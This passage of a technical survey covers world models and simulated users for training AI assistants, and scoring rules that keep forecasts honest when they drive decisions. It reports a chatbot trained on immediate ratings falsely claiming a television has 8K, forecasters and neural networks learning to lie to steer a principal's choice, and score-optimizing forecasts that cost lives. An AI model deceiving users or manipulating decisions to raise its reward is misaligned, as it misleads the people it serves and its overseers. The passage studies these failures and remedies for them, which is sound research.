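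A trained 8-billion-parameter model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it received every player's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when it received just one player's. Training a smaller model on sixteen times as many examples raised its accuracy from 59.7% to 88.4% with all the orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% with one player's.

The researchers then had an agent play ten phases of the game inside each world model, giving the model only that agent's orders. They replayed the same orders in the real game. The agent succeeded if it finished with at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) as it had at the start.

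| World model | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on game records | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on game records | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted only | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted only | 61.0% | 38.0% |

Three of the four models overstated success by 41 to 44 percentage points. An agent that played directly in the real game succeeded 65.0% of the time, so plans made inside the models did worse than playing without simulation. Part of that shortfall arose because the agent couldn't adapt its orders to the real board during replay. When Qwen3-8B received all the players' orders at each step, the agent succeeded 55.6% of the time inside the model and 50.6% on replay. This removed most of the overstatement, but not all of the shortfall from direct play.

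The overestimate grew when the agent chose among more options. When it used a world model to pick the best of several sets of orders, the predicted gain rose with the number of options, but the real gain didn't. The regressional form of Goodhart's law predicts this, because the option with the highest estimate is often one whose value the model has overestimated.

The simulated games still had some value as training data. Ni and colleagues trained policies to copy the orders from successful games, then tested them in the real game.

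| Training games | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 simulated | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 simulated | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 simulated | 47.5% |

With only 200 test games, differences of a few points mean little. But the results suggest that simulated games can supplement real ones even when the world model predicts poorly whether a plan will work.

### When to simulate the steps

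Ni and colleagues also compared step-by-step simulation with direct prediction. On records from the prediction market Polymarket, their models predicted whether a price would rise, fall or stay the same over 24 hours, either in a single forecast or hour by hour, with each predicted price feeding into the next prediction. Given only one trader's orders, the two trained models were right 58.6% and 59.0% of the time with a single forecast, and 55.6% and 57.0% hour by hour. The hourly version did worse even though it received real data on trading activity at each step.

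These gaps are small for a test of 500 cases, and the models without special training showed the opposite pattern. GPT-6-Luna was right 43.2% of the time when it made a single forecast and 56.8% when it forecast hour by hour, because it predicted no change far too often in its single forecasts. The trained models had practised on 24-hour results, which may be why they did better without the intermediate steps.

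If developers have many final results for similar actions, they should usually start with direct prediction. A university with exam records from thousands of students who used various tutors could train a model to predict the exam score from a tutoring conversation, without knowing what each student did between the conversation and the exam. The case for direct prediction is stronger when a simulation would have to cover a long period or would depend on many other people.

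But ForeCritic needed thousands of real results, and a new kind of tutor has no one-year results. A developer can build a world model sooner, because a few weeks of records show how students change from one week to the next. This is the main reason to simulate when outcomes are late. Simulation works only if the weekly predictions stay accurate over a whole year, and the evaluator still needs a way to convert the final state into an exam score.

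A sensible compromise is to simulate the first week, when the tutor's reply probably has its clearest effect, and then use a forecaster or surrogate index to predict the exam result. The Polymarket results support this idea. Knowing the other traders' orders raised a trained model's accuracy by about 22 points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order. The forecast for the rest of the year would still rely on data from students who used earlier tutors, but the university could compare the simulated week with real students' behaviour after seven days.

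## Simulating the people an AI system affects

How a tutor's reply affects the following week depends partly on what the student does next, so simulating that week requires simulating the student. Li and colleagues' survey of text world models treats a user's reply as one more state to predict, alongside webpages and command outputs. But predictions about people are harder to check, because a developer can rerun a command to check its output but can't put the same student through the same lesson twice.

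Developers use simulated people to continue a conversation, so that an AI tutor, for example, can practise with a student who answers, gets confused or gives up. They also use simulations to predict what happens to a real person afterwards, such as whether the student passes the exam. A simulation can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

### Showing the outcome before asking for a rating

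Liang and colleagues simulated the aftermath of a conversation to train their shopping chatbots. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), works as follows:

1. Advice. A simulated customer wants, say, the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions. The customer can't, and has to ask.
2. Decision. The customer buys one of the three or leaves without buying.
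3. Outcome. The simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the customer's requirement.
4. Rating. The customer compares this visit with a visit to another shop's chatbot and chooses the better service.
5. Training. The chatbot learns to produce the kind of conversation that the customer preferred.

Ordinary training on user ratings leaves out the third step. In one of the paper's examples, a customer chooses among three televisions that cost $1,860, $1,438 and $1,010. The two more expensive ones had 8K resolution, and the cheapest one's listing didn't give a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the cheapest one had 8K, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended the $1,438 television.

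Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be the true state of the world, z the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) how well the customer's later decisions turn out. Then

foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the customer's beliefs about s,

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the simulator's beliefs about s.

In their scoring, a purchase that fails the requirement is worth −1, and the cheapest one that meets it is worth 1. Suppose the chatbot's claim leaves the customer 90% sure that the $1,010 television has 8K. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the simulated chance that it has 8K is 5%, the hindsight value is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.9. A more convincing lie would raise the foresight value but not the hindsight value.

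The researchers then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person used one chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the item. The researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
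|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The differences in the last three rows are much too large to be due to chance. The study is narrow despite its 200 participants, though, because they shared ten scenarios and the chatbots' replies were written in advance.

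The method can also fail when the feedback comes from a customer who learns only about the item they bought. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with simulated outcomes described one at $950 as the only suitable option, although another at $770 also had adjustable racks. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher and had no reason to complain after learning that it met the requirement. Liang and colleagues also tried oracle hindsight, which reveals the full information. Similarly, a tutor's student who passes an exam doesn't find out that a different explanation would have taught them more.

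### How much the simulator already knew

Liang and colleagues argue that even if the simulator is inaccurate, its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has "no incentive to distort them". This holds only if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Otherwise, a false claim by the chatbot about a television could mislead the simulator as well as the customer.

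Outcomes were easy to simulate in the experiments because the researchers had generated every product from a table of features. The table recorded, for example, whether a television had 8K resolution, so simulating the outcome was closer to looking up a fact than to predicting how somebody would feel about a purchase after a year.

For the main results, the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and simulated the outcomes. In one comparison, the chatbot's own weaker model, Llama-2-7B, simulated the outcomes instead. The chatbot trained this way had a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate ratings, so the method tolerates some loss of accuracy. But a weaker model's errors may be scattered across products, in which case they partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. Nobody tested a simulator that consistently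 overrated one kind of product.

The claim fails in that case, because a systematic error restores the incentive to mislead that the method was meant to remove. If the simulator treats every television with no listed resolution as having 8K, the chatbot gets the highest reward when customers buy the one at $1,010. It can't change the simulator's error, but it can steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates. If a customer rightly suspects that this television lacks 8K, the chatbot gets more reward by talking them out of it.

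The paper's theorem doesn't cover this problem. It concerns what is lost by showing the evaluator only N steps of the future. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before and rewards range from r₁ to r₂, the error in comparing two futures is at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r₂ − r₁)/(1 − γ),

which shrinks as N grows. The result takes the N steps themselves as accurate, so a longer simulation doesn't correct a biased one.

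An AI tutor would pose a more basic problem, because the simulator could mistake a fluent explanation for an effective one. In the shopping task, the conversation affects the outcome only through what the customer buys, so the simulator can ignore what the chatbot said. But a tutor's explanation affects the exam result directly, by changing what the student knows, and the simulator has to read the explanation to predict its effect.

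The evidence that the simulated customers resembled real ones is also thin. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and for every pair the majority preferred the same shop as the model. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it on all ten pairs about once in twenty attempts. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time.

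### Rewarding a reply by the conversation that follows

A tutor that asks a student to show their working gets little credit if the reward covers only that reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rewarded each reply by simulating what came next. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, played the user. It knew the user's goal and continued the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. For a conversation t, a candidate reply m and a user's goal g, the reward is the average of R(t, m, f | g) over several simulated continuations f, where

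R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J.

S measures how well the final result matches a reference solution, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. J is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

In one example, a user asked for a program to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that included steps the user hadn't asked for. Another asked which tool and settings the user wanted. Both replies scored zero on immediate task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. After two simulated turns, the question scored far higher, because the user's answer led to a correct program. In document-editing tests, simulating more turns generally helped, and the researchers judged two turns a good balance between benefit and computation.

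They then asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants. Compared with the original model, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. It also saved time compared with a version only told to ask more questions, which some participants found repetitive.

The simulated user in this method only has to supply the missing information in a plausible order, because the reference solution is largely enough to judge whether the conversation went well. For the tutor, a developer could use the same method to reward a correct answer at the end of a lesson. The one-year exam has no reference solution, so a forecaster would still have to provide that part of the reward.

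### Role-playing models and models fitted to real users

Most developers, like Wu and colleagues, simulate a user by telling a general-purpose model to behave like one. Developers can also fine-tune a model on messages that real users wrote. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods while keeping the rest of the training the same. Both simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model and received a short description of what the user wanted. One was told to play a human user, and the other was fine-tuned on WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

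The researchers trained one copy of a small assistant against each simulator, using the same two language models to score the conversations. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They also ran the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks taken from real conversations, each with a checklist of requirements.

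| Comparison | Win rate with people | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against role-player, versus untrained | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Trained against fitted simulator, versus untrained | 58.1% | 68.4% |
| Trained against fitted simulator, versus trained against role-player | 57.3% | 63.9% |

The 95% intervals for the human results extend about four points either way. People therefore couldn't reliably distinguish the assistant trained against the role-player from the untrained one, while training against the fitted simulator gave a moderate but clear improvement. On WildBench, the fitted simulator's advantage was largest in open-ended work such as creative writing. It had no significant advantage or disadvantage in mathematics or coding, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

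More realistic role-playing helped somewhat. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the WildBench requirements, and training against the basic role-player raised this to 53.6%. The score was 56.6% when each conversation started with a real user's first message, and 57.7% when the simulated users had personality traits such as impatience. Training against the fitted simulator gave a score of 61.5%.

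Larger simulators helped mainly when the researchers had fitted them to real users. Assistants trained with fitted simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, respectively. For role-players with personalities, moving from 14 to 32 billion parameters in a newer model family raised the figure from 57.5% to 59.2%. Suh and colleagues describe this as no significant gain, and their explanation is that a stronger general-purpose model writes more fluently, which doesn't make it more like a real user. There may still be a small gain, because the assistant trained against the larger role-player won 53.3% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

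A later paper, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller advantage for fitted simulators. The assistant had 1.5 billion parameters and the simulators had 4 billion. The assistant met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements before training, 39.8% after training against a role-player, and 40.6% after training against a fitted simulator. The 0.8-point difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The role-player started from a real first message, so the closest comparison in the earlier study is between 56.6% and 61.5%. The smaller models may explain why the advantage nearly disappeared, but neither study tests this.

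CollabLLM also seems to conflict with the result from the 283 participants, since it simulated users with a role-playing model and people still preferred the trained assistant. A likely reason is that its reward included reference solutions. An unrealistic simulated user may do less damage when a known answer determines most of the score, much as the search agents in the last section learned useful habits from invented facts.

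### How simulated users differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with people. They had 451 participants work through 165 airline and retail tasks with an AI customer-service agent, then ran the same agent with 31 simulators. They scored each simulator's similarity to people out of 100 by averaging six measures: four of behaviour in the conversation, one of how often the agent succeeded, and one of the ratings given afterwards. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other in the same way.

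The simulators mostly made the agent's work too easy. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns and were polite in 15%, while the GPT-4o simulator wrote short messages in 1% and was polite in 49%. Simulated customers also gave names and order numbers before the agent asked, and when something went wrong, they tended to try another approach instead of complaining as a real customer might.

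Their ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human it seemed, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded. A developer who used such ratings as a reward would therefore be training the agent on an overestimate of how pleasant it is to deal with.

Fitting a model to real conversations didn't solve these problems. The four specialized simulators in the study scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complicated instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. These results don't contradict those on writing tasks, where the fitted simulator only had to pursue a general aim. To simulate a returning customer, a model has to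 remember details such as the order number and the complaint, and it is no use if it forgets them, even if it sounds natural.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 to stay on task and sound natural (*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*). They counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user covered at least 80% of the task, ended the conversation properly, made no basic errors such as copying out its instructions, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, 6.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 80.2% for real conversations. On tasks with seven separate requirements, the rate fell to about 13% for UserLM-2.0 but was 82% for real conversations.

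Rewarding a simulator for fooling a detector can make it less realistic if the detector stays fixed. When Gul and colleagues trained a simulator this way, it settled on a narrow range of message and conversation lengths that the detector accepted. Only 11.3% of its conversations passed the final test of naturalness, compared with 42.0% for a simulator trained with no reward for naturalness. Retraining the detector every 25 steps raised the figure to 71.8%. The simulator had scored 68.2% before reinforcement learning, so the method mostly preserved realism while making the simulator better at its task.

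A model can also judge like a user without writing like one. In *AutoSim* (2026), a general-purpose model playing someone who searches for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Yet ranking search systems by its judgements of which passages were relevant gave nearly the same order as ranking them by human assessors' judgements. This model may have judged better than the simulated customers because relevance is a narrower question than satisfaction.

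Simulated and real users agree less closely on satisfaction. Naous and colleagues trained their simulators to rate each of the assistant's replies before answering it, then compared the ratings with those of real users in 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing. The correlations were between 0.38 and 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for role-playing models of the same sizes. Even a perfect simulator would only reproduce the rating a person gives at the end of a conversation, and the shopping experiments show that this rating can be a very poor predictor of the outcome.

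### Validating a simulated user

Suh and colleagues argue that developers should judge a simulator by the assistant it trains. By this standard, a simulator is good enough if people do better with that assistant than with the untrained one, even if the simulator doesn't sound like a person. This test is more direct than comparing message lengths, and it also catches faults that nobody thought to measure. However, it requires many human choices. Distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from an even split, at two standard errors, takes about 400 independent choices, and a win rate of 52% takes about 2,500. Choices made by the same person in one conversation aren't independent, so a study that uses them needs more.

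A cheaper test is to train an assistant against one simulator and try it with another. An assistant that has merely learned the quirks of its training partner should do worse with a new one. In the experiments by Suh and colleagues, judge models scored the resulting conversations out of 100:

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained against role-player | Trained against fitted simulator |
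|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New simulator, fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player. With either fitted simulator, they score almost ten points apart, in favor of the one people preferred. But testing with the fitted simulators still overrates the assistant trained against the role-player. It beat the untrained assistant by about 12 points with both simulators, while people saw no difference between the two assistants. The judge models that produced these scores had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what these judges score highly. A cross-simulator test should therefore use new judges as well as new simulators.

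Different simulators can still share a fault. If five simulators all produce students who do the exercises a tutor suggests, testing the tutor with them won't reveal that real students skip the exercises. Zhou and colleagues accept that agreement across simulators makes a result less likely to depend on one model, but they don't accept it as a replacement for a check with people. They suggest using simulators for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to see whether the ranking of the agents holds. The smaller set would cover each subject and include both easy and hard cases.

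A simulator that passes its tests may fail later, because simulated users, like other world models, can become less accurate as training changes the assistant. Suh and colleagues suggest refitting the simulator during training, or starting each simulation partway through a real conversation and running it for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up.

In a human test, the choice of measure matters as much as the choice of participants. The 283 participants chose the replies they preferred as they read them. If Liang and colleagues had stopped there, they would have seen almost no difference between their two chatbots. Asking students which version of the tutor they liked would be a similar mistake. Instead, the university could give students a closed-book test a week later, before the one-year exam, and check whether the tutor that did best with simulated students also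 did best with real ones.

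## Paying forecasters for honest forecasts when those forecasts choose the action

A forecaster trained on former students can't affect what happened to them, but it can affect outcomes once a developer uses its forecasts to decide how the tutor acts. The forecaster then gives conditional forecasts, such as the probability that a student passes the exam if the tutor explains each step, and the probability if it sets practice problems instead. A decision rule uses these forecasts to choose an action, for example the one with the highest forecast probability of passing. Traders can also supply the forecasts through a decision market. The principal (whoever makes the decision) opens a prediction market for each action, chooses an action based on the final prices, and cancels all trades in the markets for the other actions.

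If a student gets explanations, nobody can see how well practice problems would have worked, so nobody can check the forecast for the action not taken. A false forecast can therefore earn more than an honest one, even under a proper scoring rule.

### How a false forecast can score better

Suppose a student has a 0.6 chance of passing if the tutor takes action A and a 0.1 chance if the tutor takes action B. The principal chooses the action with the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives a Brier score (lower is better) for that action alone.

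| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Real chance of passing | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | 0.10 (honest) | A | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 (false) | 0.10 (honest) | B | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The lie earns the forecaster more because B's result is easier to predict. A calibration check on real outcomes would still rate the forecaster as excellent. Students who get B pass 10% of the time, exactly as forecast, and no student gets A, so the false forecast of 0.05 for A is never tested.

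Othman and Sandholm described the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In one of their examples, two actions succeed with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and the expert receives a logarithmic score, where higher is better. An honest expert scores −0.69 on average. An expert who claims that the better action succeeds only 20% of the time scores −0.56, because the principal then takes the other action, whose outcome is easier to predict. As Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*, Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent such lies if the principal always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards accuracy regardless of which outcomes the principal wants.

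An asymmetric payment can solve part of the problem when there is a single expert. If the expert receives a share of the principal's gains, both want the best action. But Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty each trader's best strategy in a decision market where the principal always takes the action that looks best.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives an example of why markets are harder. A manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. The market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, so this trader, who agrees with the market about B, earns nothing if the manager hires B. But if the trader raises A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that,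 the manager hires A and the trader is paid for correcting A's forecast. With Brier scores, that payment averages (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. By the trader's own estimates, hiring A instead of B lowers the chance of finishing on time from 80% to 70%.

### Choosing at random and scaling the payment

Chen and colleagues published a solution in 2011. The principal gives every action some chance of being the one taken, then divides the payment by that chance. Let d(a) be the probability of taking action a, given the final forecasts, and let s(a) be the forecaster's ordinary proper score for that action. If the principal takes a, the forecaster receives s(a)/d(a). The expected payment is

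Σ d(a) × E[s(a)]/d(a) = Σ E[s(a)],

where the sums run over all actions. The probabilities cancel, so a forecaster can't gain by changing them. Each forecast earns what it would if the principal could try every action and score them all.

Suppose the principal takes the action with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. An honest forecaster has an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting A as 0.05 raises the first term to 0.54 and the total to 0.63, whichever action the principal then favours. If the principal chose randomly in this way but didn't divide the penalty by the probability of the action taken, the expected penalty would be 0.23 for the honest report and only 0.11 for the lie.

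Random choice has a price, because 5% of students get the worse action. The average chance of passing falls from 60% to 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 10% = 57.5%, or 25 fewer passes per 1,000 students. The principal can make B rarer, but the payments then become more erratic:

| Chance of taking B | Average chance of passing | Largest penalty for an honest forecaster | Standard deviation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
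| 50% | 35.0% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 57.5% | 16.2 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 81 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 810 | 8.1 |

The largest penalty comes when the principal takes B and the student passes after all. The average is 0.33 in every row, so a forecaster who cares only about the average has no preference among them. Most people would have a preference, and the proof doesn't cover forecasters who dislike risk.

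Chen and colleagues also proved that every action needs a chance above zero of being taken. If two forecasters disagree only about B, and the principal will never take B, no outcome can show which of them is right, so at least one would do no worse by copying the other's report. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the largest possible payment grows without limit. The principal can find the smallest workable chance for an action by dividing the largest unscaled payment for that action by the budget. If that payment is 0.5 and the budget is 10, the action needs at least a 5% chance.

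Traders may not believe the promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a manager who has just learned which developer is faster won't want to hire the slower one, and a trader who expects the manager to back out has the same reason to lie as if there were no promise. Chen and colleagues' guarantee also covers only each forecast on its own, so a trader who takes part several times might still mislead other traders early and profit from their mistakes later.

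A random choice is easier to accept when no option does much harm. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that used forecasts to rate the credibility of about 3,000 publications in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers could attempt only about 100 replications with newly collected data and 150 with existing data. In the simplest version, each study has the same 5% chance of a replication attempt, and successful bets on the selected studies pay 20 times as much. Because forecasts don't influence this selection, the multiplier only makes up for the many bets that never pay. When the project uses forecasts to choose studies, for instance by checking doubtful ones more often, a multiplier becomes necessary to keep the forecasts honest.

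### Paying with shares in the outcome

A principal who won't choose actions at random can pay the expert more when the chosen action turns out well. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies the case where an expert recommends an action and forecasts its result, and the principal always follows the recommendation. It shows that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal in this case amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

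In the tutor example, a share could pay 1 if the student passes and 0 otherwise. The expert can buy any fraction of a share, but the price rises steadily, so an amount m costs m²/2 in total. If the chance of passing is q, the expected profit is mq − m²/2, which is largest at m = q. If the expert recommends A, they buy 0.6 of a share and expect a profit of 0.18. If they recommend B, they buy 0.1 and expect 0.005. The expert therefore recommends A, and the amount they buy reveals their forecast of 0.6.

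The scheme can reveal which action is best and its expected utility (the average value of its results to the principal), but nothing else about the outcome. Any extra reward for accuracy would tempt the expert to recommend predictable actions. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the worst one. Under a reward based on the Brier score, an honest forecast earns 1 for the bad action and only 0.1 for the best one.

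If the only possible outcomes are passing and failing, the expected utility already gives the probability of passing, so the principal loses no information. But if the principal cares about average exam scores, the scheme can't also reward an honest forecast of how widely scores will vary or how many students will drop the course.

Hudson objects that shares require a principal to specify what outcomes are worth, which is often difficult, and that an outcome may change the principal's values or ability to report them. The requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because the principal has to judge only the outcome that occurs, once it has occurred. In the tutor example, that judgment would still come a year later.

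When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer's results generally rule out any scheme that lets an expert profit from the project's failure. This excludes short-selling, the usual way to bet that a price is too high. The principal also can't pay experts according to how much their evidence changes the forecast, which is how prediction markets pay them.

A principal with two forecasters could instead have one recommend an action and the other forecast its result. The first receives a share of the gains, and the second is rewarded using an ordinary proper scoring rule. The second forecaster can't influence the choice, so it has no reason to favour predictable actions, and it can report the full range of outcomes.

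### Forecasting something observable under every action

Forecasters have an incentive to lie because the choice of action determines which forecast is scored. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) remove this link in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* by scoring forecasts against a proxy, an observation related to the outcome but available whatever the principal decides.

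In the basic version, the principal already has some private evidence, called a signal, about one of the actions. The experts, who have signals of their own, forecast what the principal's signal will show and receive a proper score for that forecast. This leaves the principal free to take the best action every time.

In the simulation, a signal is favourable with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. An expert who is undecided before seeing a favourable signal should then put the chance of success at 2/3. The chance that the principal's signal is also favourable is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The principal can convert a forecast f of the signal back into a chance of success using 3f − 1. This conversion also triples any error in the forecast, so forecasters must be very accurate when the proxy is only weakly related to the outcome.

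If the principal has no signal, one expert can supply it as an adviser and receive a share of the gains. Or two experts can supply signals and earn rewards for agreeing, with a penalty for agreement that doesn't depend on what they saw. The second option suits late outcomes because the principal can pay everyone before the real result arrives.

All three versions assume that the signals are independent once the true outcome is fixed, and that the experts who supply a signal don't collude with those who forecast it. The principal must also know how signals relate to outcomes, or learn it from experience. In the simulation, with three learning agents and two actions, the principal's choices became as good as those of a statistical model with access to every signal after about five million steps. This shows that agents can learn to forecast a proxy well, but the principal still learned from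 real outcomes and chose partly at random during training.

A noisy proxy can also replace the outcome if its error rates are known. In the replication project, Liu and colleagues built a proxy for each result from participants' forecasts and estimated how often it was wrong in each direction. They then adjusted the Brier score so that scoring a forecast against the proxy gave, on average, the same score as the true result would. This let them award monthly prizes even though replications took about a year.

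For the tutor, the university could try both actions on small groups of students and have forecasters predict the one-week quiz scores in each group. It could then score both forecasts, whichever action it later adopted. But the forecasters would be predicting quiz scores, so an action that raised those scores through hints would still look good.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

In Hudson's solution, two or more forecasters each predict the outcome of every action, with no need for a proxy or a random choice. Once the outcome is known, each forecaster receives its own proper score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, this makes the game zero-sum. If both are honest, both get zero whichever action the principal takes, so they no longer earn more when the chosen action is easy to predict.

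The principal also needs a suitable decision rule. One option is to believe the more optimistic forecast for each action, then take the action that looks best. The following cases show how this works in the example with chances of 0.6 and 0.1:

- One forecaster reports A as 0.05 and the other is honest. The principal believes the higher figure and takes A. The liar's expected score is (0.6 − 0.05)² = 0.30 worse than the other's.
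- Both report A as 0.05. The principal takes B, and both get zero. But either could switch to the truth, which would get A chosen and earn 0.30.
- Both claim that B has a 0.9 chance. The principal takes B, and either forecaster could earn (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 by reporting 0.1, because the other's exaggeration would still get B chosen.

If both forecasters are honest about the best action, neither has a reason to change their forecast; otherwise, at least one does. Hudson proves this in general and shows that, among symmetric rules, only this zero-sum form can work. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works for a principal who maximizes expected utility.

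The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. This is more plausible for copies of one model than for human experts, but if the copies share a mistake, both score zero and neither has a reason to correct it.

The guarantee is weak for actions the principal doesn't take. A forecaster can exploit a rival's false forecast about such an action only by overstating the action's chance enough to make the principal choose it, which also loses the forecaster points. If A's chance is 0.6 and another action's is 0.55, a forecast for the other action is safe from exploitation only if it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. If the other action is B, whose chance is 0.1, any forecast below 0.6 is safe. The principal still makes the right choice, but may learn almost nothing about B.

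Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the networks raise their scores by influencing the principal's choice. Networks trained on their own scores became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the principal's utility levelled off. With joint scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that networks had already learned. It did so faster than simply removing the incentive to manipulate, provided the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of the network.

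These results are encouraging, but the main experiments didn't test choosing the best action every time, because the simulated principal usually gave every action some chance of being chosen. The results changed little when Hudson restricted the principal to actions with above-median expected utility. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models forecasting real events.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) extends this work by using competition to decide which outcomes a forecast should mention. In its example, a firm can keep its old software or install an update, and it values four outcomes at 10 (exceeds target), 9 (meets target), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure).

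| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| Update | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

The firm should keep the old software. But suppose a forecast combines the two kinds of success into one category and the two kinds of failure into another, and the firm values each category at its midpoint. The figures then become 7.40 and 7.75, and the firm installs the update even though every number in the forecast is accurate.

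Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single forecaster to reveal the categories that matter, but two forecasters together can be made to reveal them. The first proposes a short list of outcomes, and the second may split any of them further. If a split changes the decision, the second takes a large reward from the first. The first therefore does best by proposing the shortest list for which no further split would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues also used the method with language models, which picked a small set of tests to help a weaker model judge which of two programs was better.

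### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast that influences the principal's choice is an example of performative prediction, the wider problem of forecasts affecting the events they are about. Forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as when a low forecast discourages a student who then fails, or self-defeating, as when it prompts someone to help the student pass.

Hudson's example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No single forecast of such a patient's risk can be correct. If the forecast is above 70%, the patient gets extra care and the risk drops to 20%. If it is 70% or lower, the patient gets no extra care and the risk is 90%.

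A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score. Patients with that forecast don't get the extra care, and the expected Brier score is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13. A forecast just above 70% would get them the care and save most of them, but its expected score would be worse, at about 0.41. A forecaster that fully optimized its score would therefore choose 70%, even though that leads to the most deaths.

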